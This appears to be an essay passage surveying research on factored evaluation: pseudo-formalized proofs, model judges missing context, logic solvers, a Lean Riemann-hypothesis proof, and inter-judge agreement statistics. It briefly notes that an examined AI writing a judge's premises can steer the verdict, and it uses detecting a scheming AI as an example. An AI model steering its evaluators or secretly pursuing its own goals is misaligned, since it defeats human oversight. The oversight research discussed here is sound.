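Longer proofs are harder to split up. A lemma on page 20 may use a symbol from page 3 and an assumption from the start of its section. Neither is a step, so a simple list of premises would omit both. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a language model rewrite the proof first, so that each part states everything it needs. The rewritten proof is still in ordinary mathematical English but has the explicit structure of a formal proof.

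Its units are *modules*, each consisting of premises, a conclusion and a short proof of the conclusion. A module is therefore usually larger than a single step. Two structures connect the modules:

- The *dependency graph* records which modules use the conclusions of which others. It may not contain a loop, since the argument would then be circular.
- The *scope forest* records which assumptions a module inherits. If a section begins by letting *S* be a vector space, every lemma in that section inherits this, and its author needn't repeat it.

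In *Block Verification*, a model judge checks one module at a time. It sees the module's own and inherited premises, its conclusion and its proof. It also sees the statements of any other modules the proof uses, but not their proofs. It assumes those modules are correct, and checks that the proof has established the conditions of each lemma before using it.

One example comes from a faulty solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early lemma shows that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since a set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the early lemma too. The two statements are some distance apart in the original solution, but the judge of the later module sees them together and finds the error.

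The method also limits how much each judge has to read. Suppose that no module's premises, conclusion or proof is longer than *L* characters, and that scopes are never more than *D* levels deep. A module then inherits from at most *D* others. It can use at most *L* others, because its proof needs at least one character to name each one. Barkallah and colleagues conclude that a judge never needs to read more than a fixed multiple of *L*(*L* + *D* + 1) characters, however many modules the proof has. This matters because language models tend to become less accurate as their input gets longer. But the limit applies only if someone has already divided the proof into short modules, and it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

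The most dangerous error in rewriting is for the model to silently repair the mistake that the judges are supposed to find. The model is instructed not to do this, and a further check compares each module with the original proof. A last model, the *calibrator*, then reads all the objections and decides which ones count by a standard the user sets. A mathematician about to publish may want a stricter standard than a competition grader, one that counts every ambiguity.

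Barkallah and colleagues compared several versions of the method on *Hard2Verify*, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems in which people have labelled every step. They measured how well each version found errors, so *precision* here is the share of objections that are right and *recall* is the share of wrong steps that the judges find. (Ought's precision and recall were about accepting true claims.) The baseline is a model judge that reads the whole solution once and labels every step:

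| What the model judges see | Result |
|---|---|
| The problem and one step | Lower precision and lower recall than judging one step with the whole solution in view |
| One step to judge, with the whole solution in view | Few false alarms, but about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as the baseline finds in one |
| The whole rewritten proof at once | Better than the baseline |
| One module at a time, with no calibrator | Worse than the baseline |
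| One module at a time, with a calibrator | Best |

The isolated judges in the first row did badly, but their task was harder than factored evaluation requires. They saw the problem and the step without the step's premises, which is less than the sufficient context. *Hard2Verify* also counts a step as wrong if it inherits an error, and a judge can't recognise an inherited error without seeing the earlier steps. That explains some of the errors these judges missed. They also rejected sound steps, probably in many cases because they couldn't see where the steps came from.

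The second row shows that dividing the work into many calls isn't enough. The rewritten proof helps even when a single judge reads all of it, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from stating the premises explicitly. The method also needs the calibrator, which sorts the objections, grades the original steps again, and can report errors that the module judges missed. So in the version that works best, isolated judges look for problems and a judge who sees the whole proof decides which ones are real.

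On *Hard2Verify*, after eight runs, the full method and the baseline each found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the full method raised 28% fewer false alarms per solution. A harder test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. In one case, the author explained that a proof had ignored one of the two equations defining an object, and that nobody now knows whether the main result is true. The full method again did better than the baseline, but after eight runs both missed roughly 40% of the known errors. On a subset of 35 papers, the full method beat the baseline with each of three models of increasing strength, so its advantage isn't limited to weak models.

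The most demanding test used AI-written research proofs from the First Proof project, which mathematicians had refereed. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the full method had a recall of 0.66 at a precision of 0.77, and the baseline had a recall of 0.54 at a precision of 0.76. The referees had reported 24 errors in 16 proofs, so the difference in recall is about three errors. The result is encouraging and agrees with the larger tests, but the sample is too small to show much on its own.

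### What model judges do when the evidence is missing

A judge who can't see a necessary premise ought to be unsure. An overseer could then treat a low or middling rating as a signal to supply more context. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges often behave worse than this.

Researchers studied *tool calls*, in which an AI agent runs a piece of software and has to fill in values, such as the ID of a rental car. A model judge rates whether each value is right. In one case, the agent had taken the correct car ID from a long list of search results. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of the list, and the ID came later, so all four rejected the correct value. This difficulty is realistic, because companies shorten the history in similar ways to save space.

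Ma and colleagues then built 257 cases in which the correct value was one of eight entries in a list. In one version the judge could see the correct entry, and in the other it was in the part that had been cut off. Some wrong entries were visible in both. The team measured how often a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The four judges scored between 92% and nearly 100% when the correct entry was in view, and between 40% and 49% when it wasn't. When the correct entry was hidden and the wrong one was visible in both versions, they scored only 27% to 40%, so they usually preferred the value they could see. Three of the judges could take in the full history, and they scored at least 98% when they were given it.

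When a judge hasn't seen the passage that matters, a confident verdict is worse for factored evaluation than an uncertain one, because the overseer gets no hint that anything is missing.

Showing the judge the right passage doesn't always help either. Some correct values were defaults, which the software uses when the user doesn't specify a value. The seven judges in this comparison could see a description of the software that stated the default, but they accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation. Repeating the default made almost no difference. The judges accepted defaults more often when a text explained that the default applied because the user hadn't asked for anything else. By Mukherjee and colleagues' definition, the judges already had every premise they needed without this explanation, so a particular judge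 can need more than the premises that are sufficient for a careful reader.

Ma and colleagues address this by having a separate model read the full history and write down what the value should be and where it comes from. This model doesn't see the value the agent proposed, so it can't simply copy it. The judge then reads this note along with its usual excerpt. In the cases with the hidden entry, all four judges' scores rose to at least 98%. But the judges also followed the note when it was wrong. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the notes with a wrong one that a real model had produced, the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. Whoever writes the premises can therefore decide the verdict, which is a serious weakness if the writer is the AI system being examined.

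The largest judge in these tests had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and it gave its main ratings without reasoning first. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, found little sign that stronger judges cope better. They had three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each judge 1,100 claims with and without the document that was supposed to support them. Their measure averages the share of bad items that a judge flags and the share of good ones that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the document beat the strongest one without it, although their prices differ by a factor of at least ten.

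Their example shows why extra ability doesn't help. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge who saw only this reply, which reads like a careful answer, found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. But one of the passages gave a range of prices per square foot, and the same judge saw the mistake at once when shown the passages. Even a more capable judge couldn't have learned from the reply alone that the passages contained prices.

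Kumar and colleagues also varied what the judge saw, which gives rough sizes for the effects of different kinds of context:

- **The right source among irrelevant documents.** Adding two to ten of these cost only 2 to 5 points of recall.
- **The wrong source.** Swapping the true source for one that belonged to another question produced 20.9 false alarms per correct answer. The judge raised 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.
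- **A small part of the source.** With only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its recall. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer, more than the researchers had allowed for in advance.
- **Another correct answer.** A good human-written summary of the same news article, placed next to the article, lowered the judge's score from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge seems to have objected to true sentences because the other summary didn't mention them. On questions with only one right answer, a reference answer helped instead.

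The 11% result supports premise 2, because it suggests that a judge can work from a small excerpt if the right passage is in it. But it comes from errors that people had marked in answers based on a few retrieved passages. In a long document, choosing sentences by their closeness to the claim could easily miss a page like page 301, which is about demolishing houses and might not mention trams. The researchers' other forecasts are also a reason for caution. They wrote down 83 specific predictions before running their tests, and 32 of the 81 they tested held as strongly as they had required.

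Missing context does further damage if a model acts on the verdicts. In one test, a language model had to follow instructions with several requirements and then revise its answer using a judge's comments. When the judge saw only the answer and not the instructions, the share of requirements the model met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments raised the share to 87%.

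### Handing the inference to a logic solver

A model judge must decide whether a step's premises are right and whether its claim follows from them. Software can decide the latter exactly if someone translates the step into logic. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reasoning about law, medicine and simple sets of rules. A language model translates each step of a chain of thought into a logical formula. A *solver*, a program that decides whether formulas are consistent, then checks whether the formula follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the language model looks for further premises in the question, the source document or common sense.

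In their example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his father Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The second step says that Charlie is at most 18. This doesn't follow from his year of birth until the model adds a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The third step says that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the source document, which has a more generous rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. The solver can then derive the conclusion from the earlier steps without any added premise.

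A step can fail in three ways:

- It is a *contradiction* if the earlier statements imply that it is false.
- It is *ungrounded* if the model can't find premises that would support it.
- It is *untranslatable* if the model can't express it in the available logic.

Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. The method lists the unstated assumptions behind a step, so people checking the step no longer have to work them out and only have to decide whether to accept them.

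Even specialists can easily confuse a contradiction with a lack of support. Feng and colleagues write that their method would report a contradiction if the second step had been that Charlie is at most 15. But the common-sense premise is only that Charlie is at most 18, which is compatible with being at most 15, so the solver should call the step ungrounded. The method would still reject the step, but the slip shows how a formula can be slightly weaker than its author intended.

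Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method accepted only 45% of chains of thought on a set of logic puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on questions about tax law. Accepted chains reached the right answer 94%, 84% and 87% of the time, compared with 76%, 81% and 80% for all chains. Acceptance is therefore some evidence that the answer is right, though on the biomedical questions accuracy was only three percentage points higher. These figures measure only the accuracy of the answers, and a chain with a bad step can still reach the right answer.

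The solver never mistakes an invalid deduction for a valid one, but it doesn't check whether the formulas it receives are correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may mistranslate a step or introduce a false premise, and they use another model as a judge to look for bad premises. Text elsewhere in the source can still overturn a step by making one of its premises false. Suppose that another section of the benefit rules excluded married children. The deduction about Charlie would still be valid, but the premise that all children under 21 who live with a parent qualify would be false. A judge could find that fault only by reading the other section.

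### Formal proof as the limiting case

If people write the whole argument in a formal language from the start, nobody has to translate its steps or guess their premises. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are far too many steps for people. In Lean, the language that many mathematicians now use, a small program called the *kernel* checks every inference. Each step names exactly the definitions and earlier results it uses, so its sufficient context is explicit. Because every step is a strict deduction, nothing elsewhere in the file can overturn it.

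The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof made with the company's AI model, Claude. It has 17 million lines, which no person could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, on four grounds:

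1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
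4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including ones that other people had written in different programming languages.

The checks guarded against some unusual ways a proof can go wrong. An extra axiom could simply assume the result, so Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 modules and confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A checker could be faulty, so two of them come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, given the usual axioms of set theory. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

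Computers can do almost all of this, but a person has to do the first item on the list, which is to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This is a much smaller job than reading the proof. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the release's theorems take a little over twenty lines to state. They include versions of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, and the statements of these versions were new and not part of Mathlib. In two of them, a single "less than" sign excludes zeros that the hypothesis was never meant to cover. If the sign were "less than or equal to" instead, the statement would be false.

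Less famous results get less attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns readers to run several tests before they trust AI-generated Lean code, and notes that Lean itself has had a bug that affected its reliability. The month before, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A proof checker can confirm every step in the proof of that corollary, but a reader still has to notice that the corollary isn't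 the conjecture.

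## What disagreement about a step is, and how it is measured

Premise 3 of the case for factored evaluation is that competent judges largely agree about steps. Ought's judges often disagreed, and their credences for the same step of a film-review argument could cover much of the scale. How much such disagreement matters depends on its cause. A third judge can settle the matter if one judge misread a number, but only adds another opinion if the two differ about how much a quotation proves.

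### Why judges differ

Take an invented step from the tram argument. The premise is that 41,000 residents live near Line A's stops and 26,000 near Line B's, and the claim is that Line A will carry more passengers. One judge accepts the step and another rejects it. The second judge may have had any of these reasons:

- A slip of attention: the judge swapped the two figures.
- Unclear instructions: the judge doubts the planners' count, and rated whether the claim is true instead of whether it follows from the premise.
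- A different threshold: both judges think the claim is 75% likely given the premise, but the first calls a step valid at 70% and the second at 90%.
- Different background knowledge: the judge knows that Line B stops at a university whose students live elsewhere.
- Ambiguous wording: the judge took "more passengers" to mean more per kilometre of track, not more per day.
- A different view of the evidence: the judge read the same words in the same way, knows the same facts and uses the same threshold, but thinks that the number of residents is a poor guide to the number of passengers.

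An overseer who wants more agreement can hire more judges, improve the instructions or ask for smaller steps. Each remedy works on some of these causes and not on others:

| Cause | More judges | Better instructions | Smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | Outvote it | Help a little | Leave less to misread |
| Unclear instructions | No help | Remove it | No help |
| Threshold | Only show the spread | Remove most of it, by fixing a cut-off or asking for a probability | No help |
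| Background knowledge | Help if one judge knows the fact and the overseer listens | Can only tell judges to ignore what they know | Help if the author writes the fact down as a premise |
| Wording | Only show the spread | Help a little | Help if the author defines the term |
| View of the evidence | Only show the spread | No help | Show where the disagreement is, without ending it |

When judges differ in what they know or notice, a majority vote can overrule a judge who is right. The annotators of *X-PARADE* (2023), a dataset of paired paragraphs in different languages, marked which parts of one paragraph a reader could infer from the other. Some annotators found an inference that the rest had missed, so the researchers could count a passage as inferable if one person had found a way to infer it. Judges can also miss reasons to reject an inference. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement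 Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) traces its annotators' disagreements to the difficulty of imagining a scenario other than the first one that comes to mind. An overseer therefore needs the judges' explanations as well as their votes.

Explanations also show when judges agree by accident. Weber (2008) recounts a study in which thirteen mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of the six gave a legitimate mathematical reason. In another study Weber recounts, eight undergraduates judged short arguments about divisibility by 3 no better than chance at first, but improved when the interviewer's questions made them reflect. More care could therefore fix some of their early mistakes.

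### Four measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of steps on which two judges give the same verdict. Two judges who accept nearly everything agree most of the time, even if they never read the steps. Three other statistics are meant to correct for this.

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

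A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The term *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge accepted their usual number of steps but picked them at random. If the judges accept shares *a* and *b* of the steps, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no verdicts, *p*ₑ = 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of *a* and *b*. This is at most 50% and shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided, while kappa's chance agreement grows.

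*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the steps. Alpha works with any number of judges, even if some skipped steps. It can also treat credences of 40% and 50% as closer together than 10% and 90%, so it would suit ratings like those in Ought's experiment. When two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on many steps and accept equally often, alpha almost equals kappa.

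Now suppose that two judges rate 200 steps and agree on 170 of them. The table compares a case in which each accepts 90% of the steps with one in which each accepts half:

| | Each accepts 90% | Each accepts 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 165 | 85 |
| Both reject | 5 | 85 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.17 | 0.70 |
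| Gwet's AC1 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

In the first case, kappa's chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, close to the observed 0.85, so kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17. In the second case, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70. Statisticians call kappa's sharp drop in the first case the *kappa paradox*. AC1's chance agreement in the first case is only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.67 / 0.82 ≈ 0.82.

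The same two judges could produce both columns. Suppose that each is right about 92% of the time, on good and bad steps alike, and that their mistakes are independent. They will then agree on about 85% of steps, regardless of how many are bad. If half the steps are bad, kappa is 0.70. If only about 2% are bad, kappa is 0.17. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the judges are incompetent, since it might only mean that few of the steps were bad.

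The low figure is still informative. With 2% bad steps, each judge rejects about 20 of the 200, and about 16 of those rejections are false alarms. When one judge rejects a step, the other agrees only a quarter of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, one rejected step is enough to reject the whole tree, so an overseer needs to know whether a second judge would confirm a rejection. Percent agreement and AC1 mostly reflect agreement on the many steps that neither judge rejects. For factored evaluation, the most useful figure to report alongside them is the share of one judge's rejections that another judge repeats.

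### Scientists judging peer-review comments

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found this pattern in real data. They split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms, some by human reviewers and some by AI models. Then 45 scientists from the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether it had enough evidence behind it. A single criticism is about as small as a step, though these judges could consult the whole paper. For 27 papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently:

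| What the scientists judged | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of human comments | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Correctness of AI comments | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Significance of all comments (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Sufficiency of evidence for all comments | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Significance is by far the most subjective question when measured by percent agreement or AC1, but when measured by kappa, the scientists agreed more about significance than about the correctness of human comments. Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure because of the kappa paradox, and they describe agreement on correctness as almost perfect.

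That description fits the typical comment, which both scientists accepted, but not the rejected ones. The published figures imply that both scientists rejected only about 10 of the 568 human comments and disagreed on about 87. When one scientist called a human comment incorrect, the other agreed roughly one time in five. For the 340 AI comments, the figures imply about 25 joint rejections and 42 disagreements, so the other scientist agreed a little more than half the time. The AI comments had a fixed format, with a main point followed by quotations, which may have made their errors easier to identify.

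Better instructions might have reduced the disagreement. The scientists had to choose "Correct" only if every aspect of the main point was correct and clearly stated, and "Not Correct" if they had any slight doubt. This combines truth with clarity and leaves each scientist to decide what counts as a slight doubt. The scientists also had no training session in which to compare their standards.

Graders can disagree even when they share a rubric. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two people graded 171 answers to calculus questions using the same detailed criteria and gave identical scores to only about 45% of them. Partial credit makes exact agreement harder than it would be with yes-or-no verdicts, but many of the scores differed by more than one level. Scores can differ much more when the rubrics are different. For one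 answer about the maximum of a function, a teaching assistant gave 2 points and an AI grader gave 5, because the teaching assistant's rubric had a few coarse levels while the AI's gave separate credit for each part of the solution. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible.

### Mathematicians judging the same proof

Experts should agree about short proofs if they agree about anything. *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* (Weber, 2015) collects statements to this effect from mathematicians and philosophers, including the claim that mathematicians don't think an argument can be a proof for one reader and not for another.

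Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 research mathematicians one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then gave those who had accepted it a reason that others had raised for rejecting it, and most didn't change their minds.

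Inattention can't explain this last result, since people who overlook a gap usually admit it when someone points it out. These mathematicians presumably saw the gap and thought it acceptable. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. In factored evaluation, then, judges may still disagree after reading a rebuttal, such as those Ought added to its trees, even if the rebuttal is accurate and they understand it.

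Mathematicians seem to disagree mainly about unusual arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were proofs. According to the summary in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021), 62% judged a computer-assisted proof valid, and 39% judged a purely visual one valid. More than 98% agreed on the other three arguments. Two of those were ordinary textbook proofs, and the third, which everyone rejected, argued only from examples. The mathematicians who disagreed about the unusual proofs knew that many colleagues might not share their view.

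Weber's slides describe a similar survey. To rule out several causes of disagreement, the 108 participants were asked to assume that every statement in a proof was true and every calculation correct, and to judge only the type of reasoning. The slides include a published proof of a formula for π that consists of one command to Mathematica, a computer algebra program. Weber suggests that a typical proof is convincing, is understandable to a person, has only gaps that a reader can fill, and uses accepted kinds of inference. Mathematicians agree about arguments that have all of these properties, but when an argument has only some, as the Mathematica proof does, they differ about which ones matter.

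The standard can even change within one person. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments said to come from either colleagues or undergraduates. Their evaluations of the same argument depended on who they thought had written it. Hiding the author's identity won't fully prevent this, because the judge may still imagine an author.

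People who compare arguments instead of rating them don't need a shared threshold. Davies and colleagues showed 29 mathematicians pairs of short answers to the question of what mathematicians mean by proof, and had them pick the better answer in each pair. When the researchers split the judges randomly into two groups, the groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.39 for ten people without mathematical training, so the mathematicians weren't agreeing only about the quality of the prose. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, also used comparisons, and found extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians about how well several proofs of the same proposition explain it. By contrast, *As Thurston Says* describes a survey in which 112 mathematicians rated a single proof on twenty adjectives and fell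 into three groups with very different opinions of it. Group membership was not significantly linked to field or career stage.

These studies asked different questions, so the method of comparison may not account for all of the improvement. An overseer also can't tell from a ranking alone which steps should pass and which should fail, though a ranking could still help in choosing the better of two versions of a step.

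### Readers judging whether one sentence follows from another

Most steps in an argument about trams or films resemble the sentence pairs used in *natural language inference*, rather than proofs. In this standard language research task, people or models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked online workers almost the same question that Ought asked its judges. The workers had to assume that the first sentence was true and use a slider to indicate how likely the second one was.

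They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and collected 50 ratings per pair. They then removed workers whose ratings fitted badly with everyone else's or who had too few usable ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others. This cleaning should have eliminated many slips and some differences in threshold.

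Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then asked whether the remaining differences were noise around one right answer. If so, a single bell curve should describe a pair's ratings. They fitted one curve to most of the ratings, fitted a second model that could use several curves, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. But for 20% of pairs, the second model found another sizable group of ratings, and such groups generally helped predict the held-back ratings.

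Some of these splits were about the meaning of a word, such as whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, or whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be right about it. Adding more raters made it clearer that there were two camps but didn't resolve the disagreement. Averaging the two camps' ratings can produce a rating that hardly anyone would give.

This is a problem for small panels. Suppose four in five people would accept a step and one in five would reject it. A random panel of four has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of including no one who would reject the step. If the most sceptical judge decides, those panels pass the step and the other 59% fail it. The verdict then depends on who happens to be on the panel, which is how premise 3 can fail.

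Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether context reduces disagreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word with a related one, and asked whether the new sentence followed from the original. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole original paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, raters who saw only the words generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. Raters who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal split into a larger group that thought the second sentence contradicted the first and a smaller group that stayed neutral.

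Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could increase the variance without any real difference of opinion. But random mistakes shouldn't divide people into two camps, and the researchers' measure of such divisions nearly doubled between words and sentences (from 0.11 to 0.21). It stayed about the same for paragraphs (0.22). The researchers call the study exploratory and suggest that people who see little context fall back on the same default reading.

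If that's right, isolated judges might agree more than judges who see everything. That isn't necessarily good for factored evaluation, because a whole panel can share a default reading and be wrong, as with the "kids" and "brats" in Ought's activists example. An overseer who chooses the amount of context that produces the most agreement may show too little.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes handling a word with two meanings by detecting the ambiguity, writing a version of the text for each meaning, and judging the versions separately. An argument's author could do the same with a disputed step, for instance by saying whether "swat" means "hit hard". Judges who disagreed about the original step should then agree about each version, but this doesn't help when people understand the words in the same way and still differ about the evidence.

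### Pieces that still need judgment

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that experts will still disagree about some pieces of a research task. It bases this prediction on a distinction between *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, and *fuzzy* tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define exactly what they look for. The troublesome tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, as when 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

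Suppose developers want to know whether a new AI system is *scheming*, meaning it secretly pursues a goal of its own. They divide this question into pieces, many of them clear-cut. But one piece might be how far the results of an experiment on another model, one built to misbehave, apply to the new system. Experts may disagree about this, and if the judge gets it wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be invalid. According to the paper, dividing the question still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

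Even if the condition holds, the gain can be small. For example, a judge might assess 70% of whole arguments correctly, whether they are sound or flawed. If each argument is split into four steps, judges might assess 85% of the steps correctly, with independent mistakes. Their error rate on each step is then half the rate for whole arguments. Under the weakest-link rule, a sound argument passes with probability 0.85⁴, or 52%, and an argument with one bad step passes with probability 0.15 × 0.85³, or 9%. If half of all arguments are flawed, the final verdict is right about 71% of the time, barely more than before. False acceptances fall from 30% to 9%, which may justify the extra work, but false rejections rise from 30% to 48%. For a substantial gain in overall accuracy, the steps must be much easier to judge than the whole argument, and easier still as their number grows.

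There isn't much evidence on whether small judgments are easier than large ones. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because NeurIPS accepts only a minority of papers, the fairer comparison is with the rarer verdict on a criticism, "incorrect", rather than with the 85% agreement about single criticisms. A second scientist confirmed that verdict about one time in five for human comments and about half the time for AI comments. By this measure the small judgments don't look easier than the large one, although the papers and the questions were too different for a firm conclusion. Ought's comparison of shallow and deeper trees didn't settle the matter either.

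The studies of mathematicians suggest that the answer varies from step to step. Experts nearly all agree about standard inferences, so an argument made mostly of these should benefit from being split. Most of the disagreement would then be about a few unusual steps. An overseer could at least learn that the case for Line A depends on, say, whether resident numbers predict passenger numbers, and spend the afternoon on that question.

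The condition concerns *correct* judgment, so measuring agreement isn't enough to test it. If every step has a right answer, two judges who disagree on 15% of steps must have an average error rate of at least 7.5%, since at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Their error rate could be much higher, because both can be wrong about steps on which they agree. Testing the condition requires arguments whose quality someone already knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using questions that specialists can answer but outsiders can't, or finished research whose results are known. One group of outsiders could then judge whole arguments while another judges the pieces, and researchers could compare both groups' judgments with the right answers.

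## How much judges disagree about reasoning written by AI

Most of the judges in these studies read text written by people, but an overseer will mostly be checking text written by models, which can be harder to judge. Referees of AI-written mathematics often complained that the routine parts were very detailed, while the hardest steps got only a vague sentence or a citation that didn't support them.

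Studies have measured agreement among judges on model-written reasoning, from arithmetic to research mathematics. Their results can't be ranked by the figures alone, because the judges rated different things (a step, the first error or a whole proof) and saw different amounts of text, and the studies used different statistics to summarise agreement.

### Short answers to questions

The highest agreement figure, a kappa of 0.93, is also one of the oldest. It comes from *GRACE* (2023), in which people looked for the first major error in model-written solutions to simple arithmetic problems. This task leaves very little room for disagreement, because a sum is either right or wrong and judges who only have to find the first error don't have to decide how to label the steps that depend on it.

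*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset of chains of thought that three language models wrote in answer to general questions, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Annotators checked every step.

The researchers split the checking into two jobs because they thought doing one could interfere with the other. In the first, annotators read the question and the whole answer, assumed every stated fact was true, and decided whether each inference followed from the steps before it. In the second, annotators compared each factual claim with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. Five people from a pool of 13 did each job for each answer, after three pilot rounds to select and train them.

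Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the factual claims and 0.46 for the inferences. These values look low partly because bad inferences were rare. In the main part of the dataset, 87.5% of the inferences were correct. If annotators had used only two labels in that proportion, an alpha of 0.46 would mean two of them agreed about 88% of the time, a rate similar to that of the scientists who judged peer-review comments for Kim and colleagues.

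Jacovi and colleagues called a step undecided if no label got three of the five votes. About 6% of steps were undecided, but a single undecided step made the whole answer undecided, which happened to 18% of answers. Disagreement accumulates over the steps of an argument the same way errors do. The undecided answers were also somewhat longer, averaging 3.8 steps against 3.4 for the rest by the published counts, though Jacovi and colleagues report an average of 5.1 for the undecided ones.

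Each annotator had to justify each label in writing, so the researchers could look for causes. A step could have several:

- Among the undecided inferences, 42% involved a problem with a calculation or unit, 31% an unclear reference or standard of comparison, and 29% an invalid inference in an earlier step.
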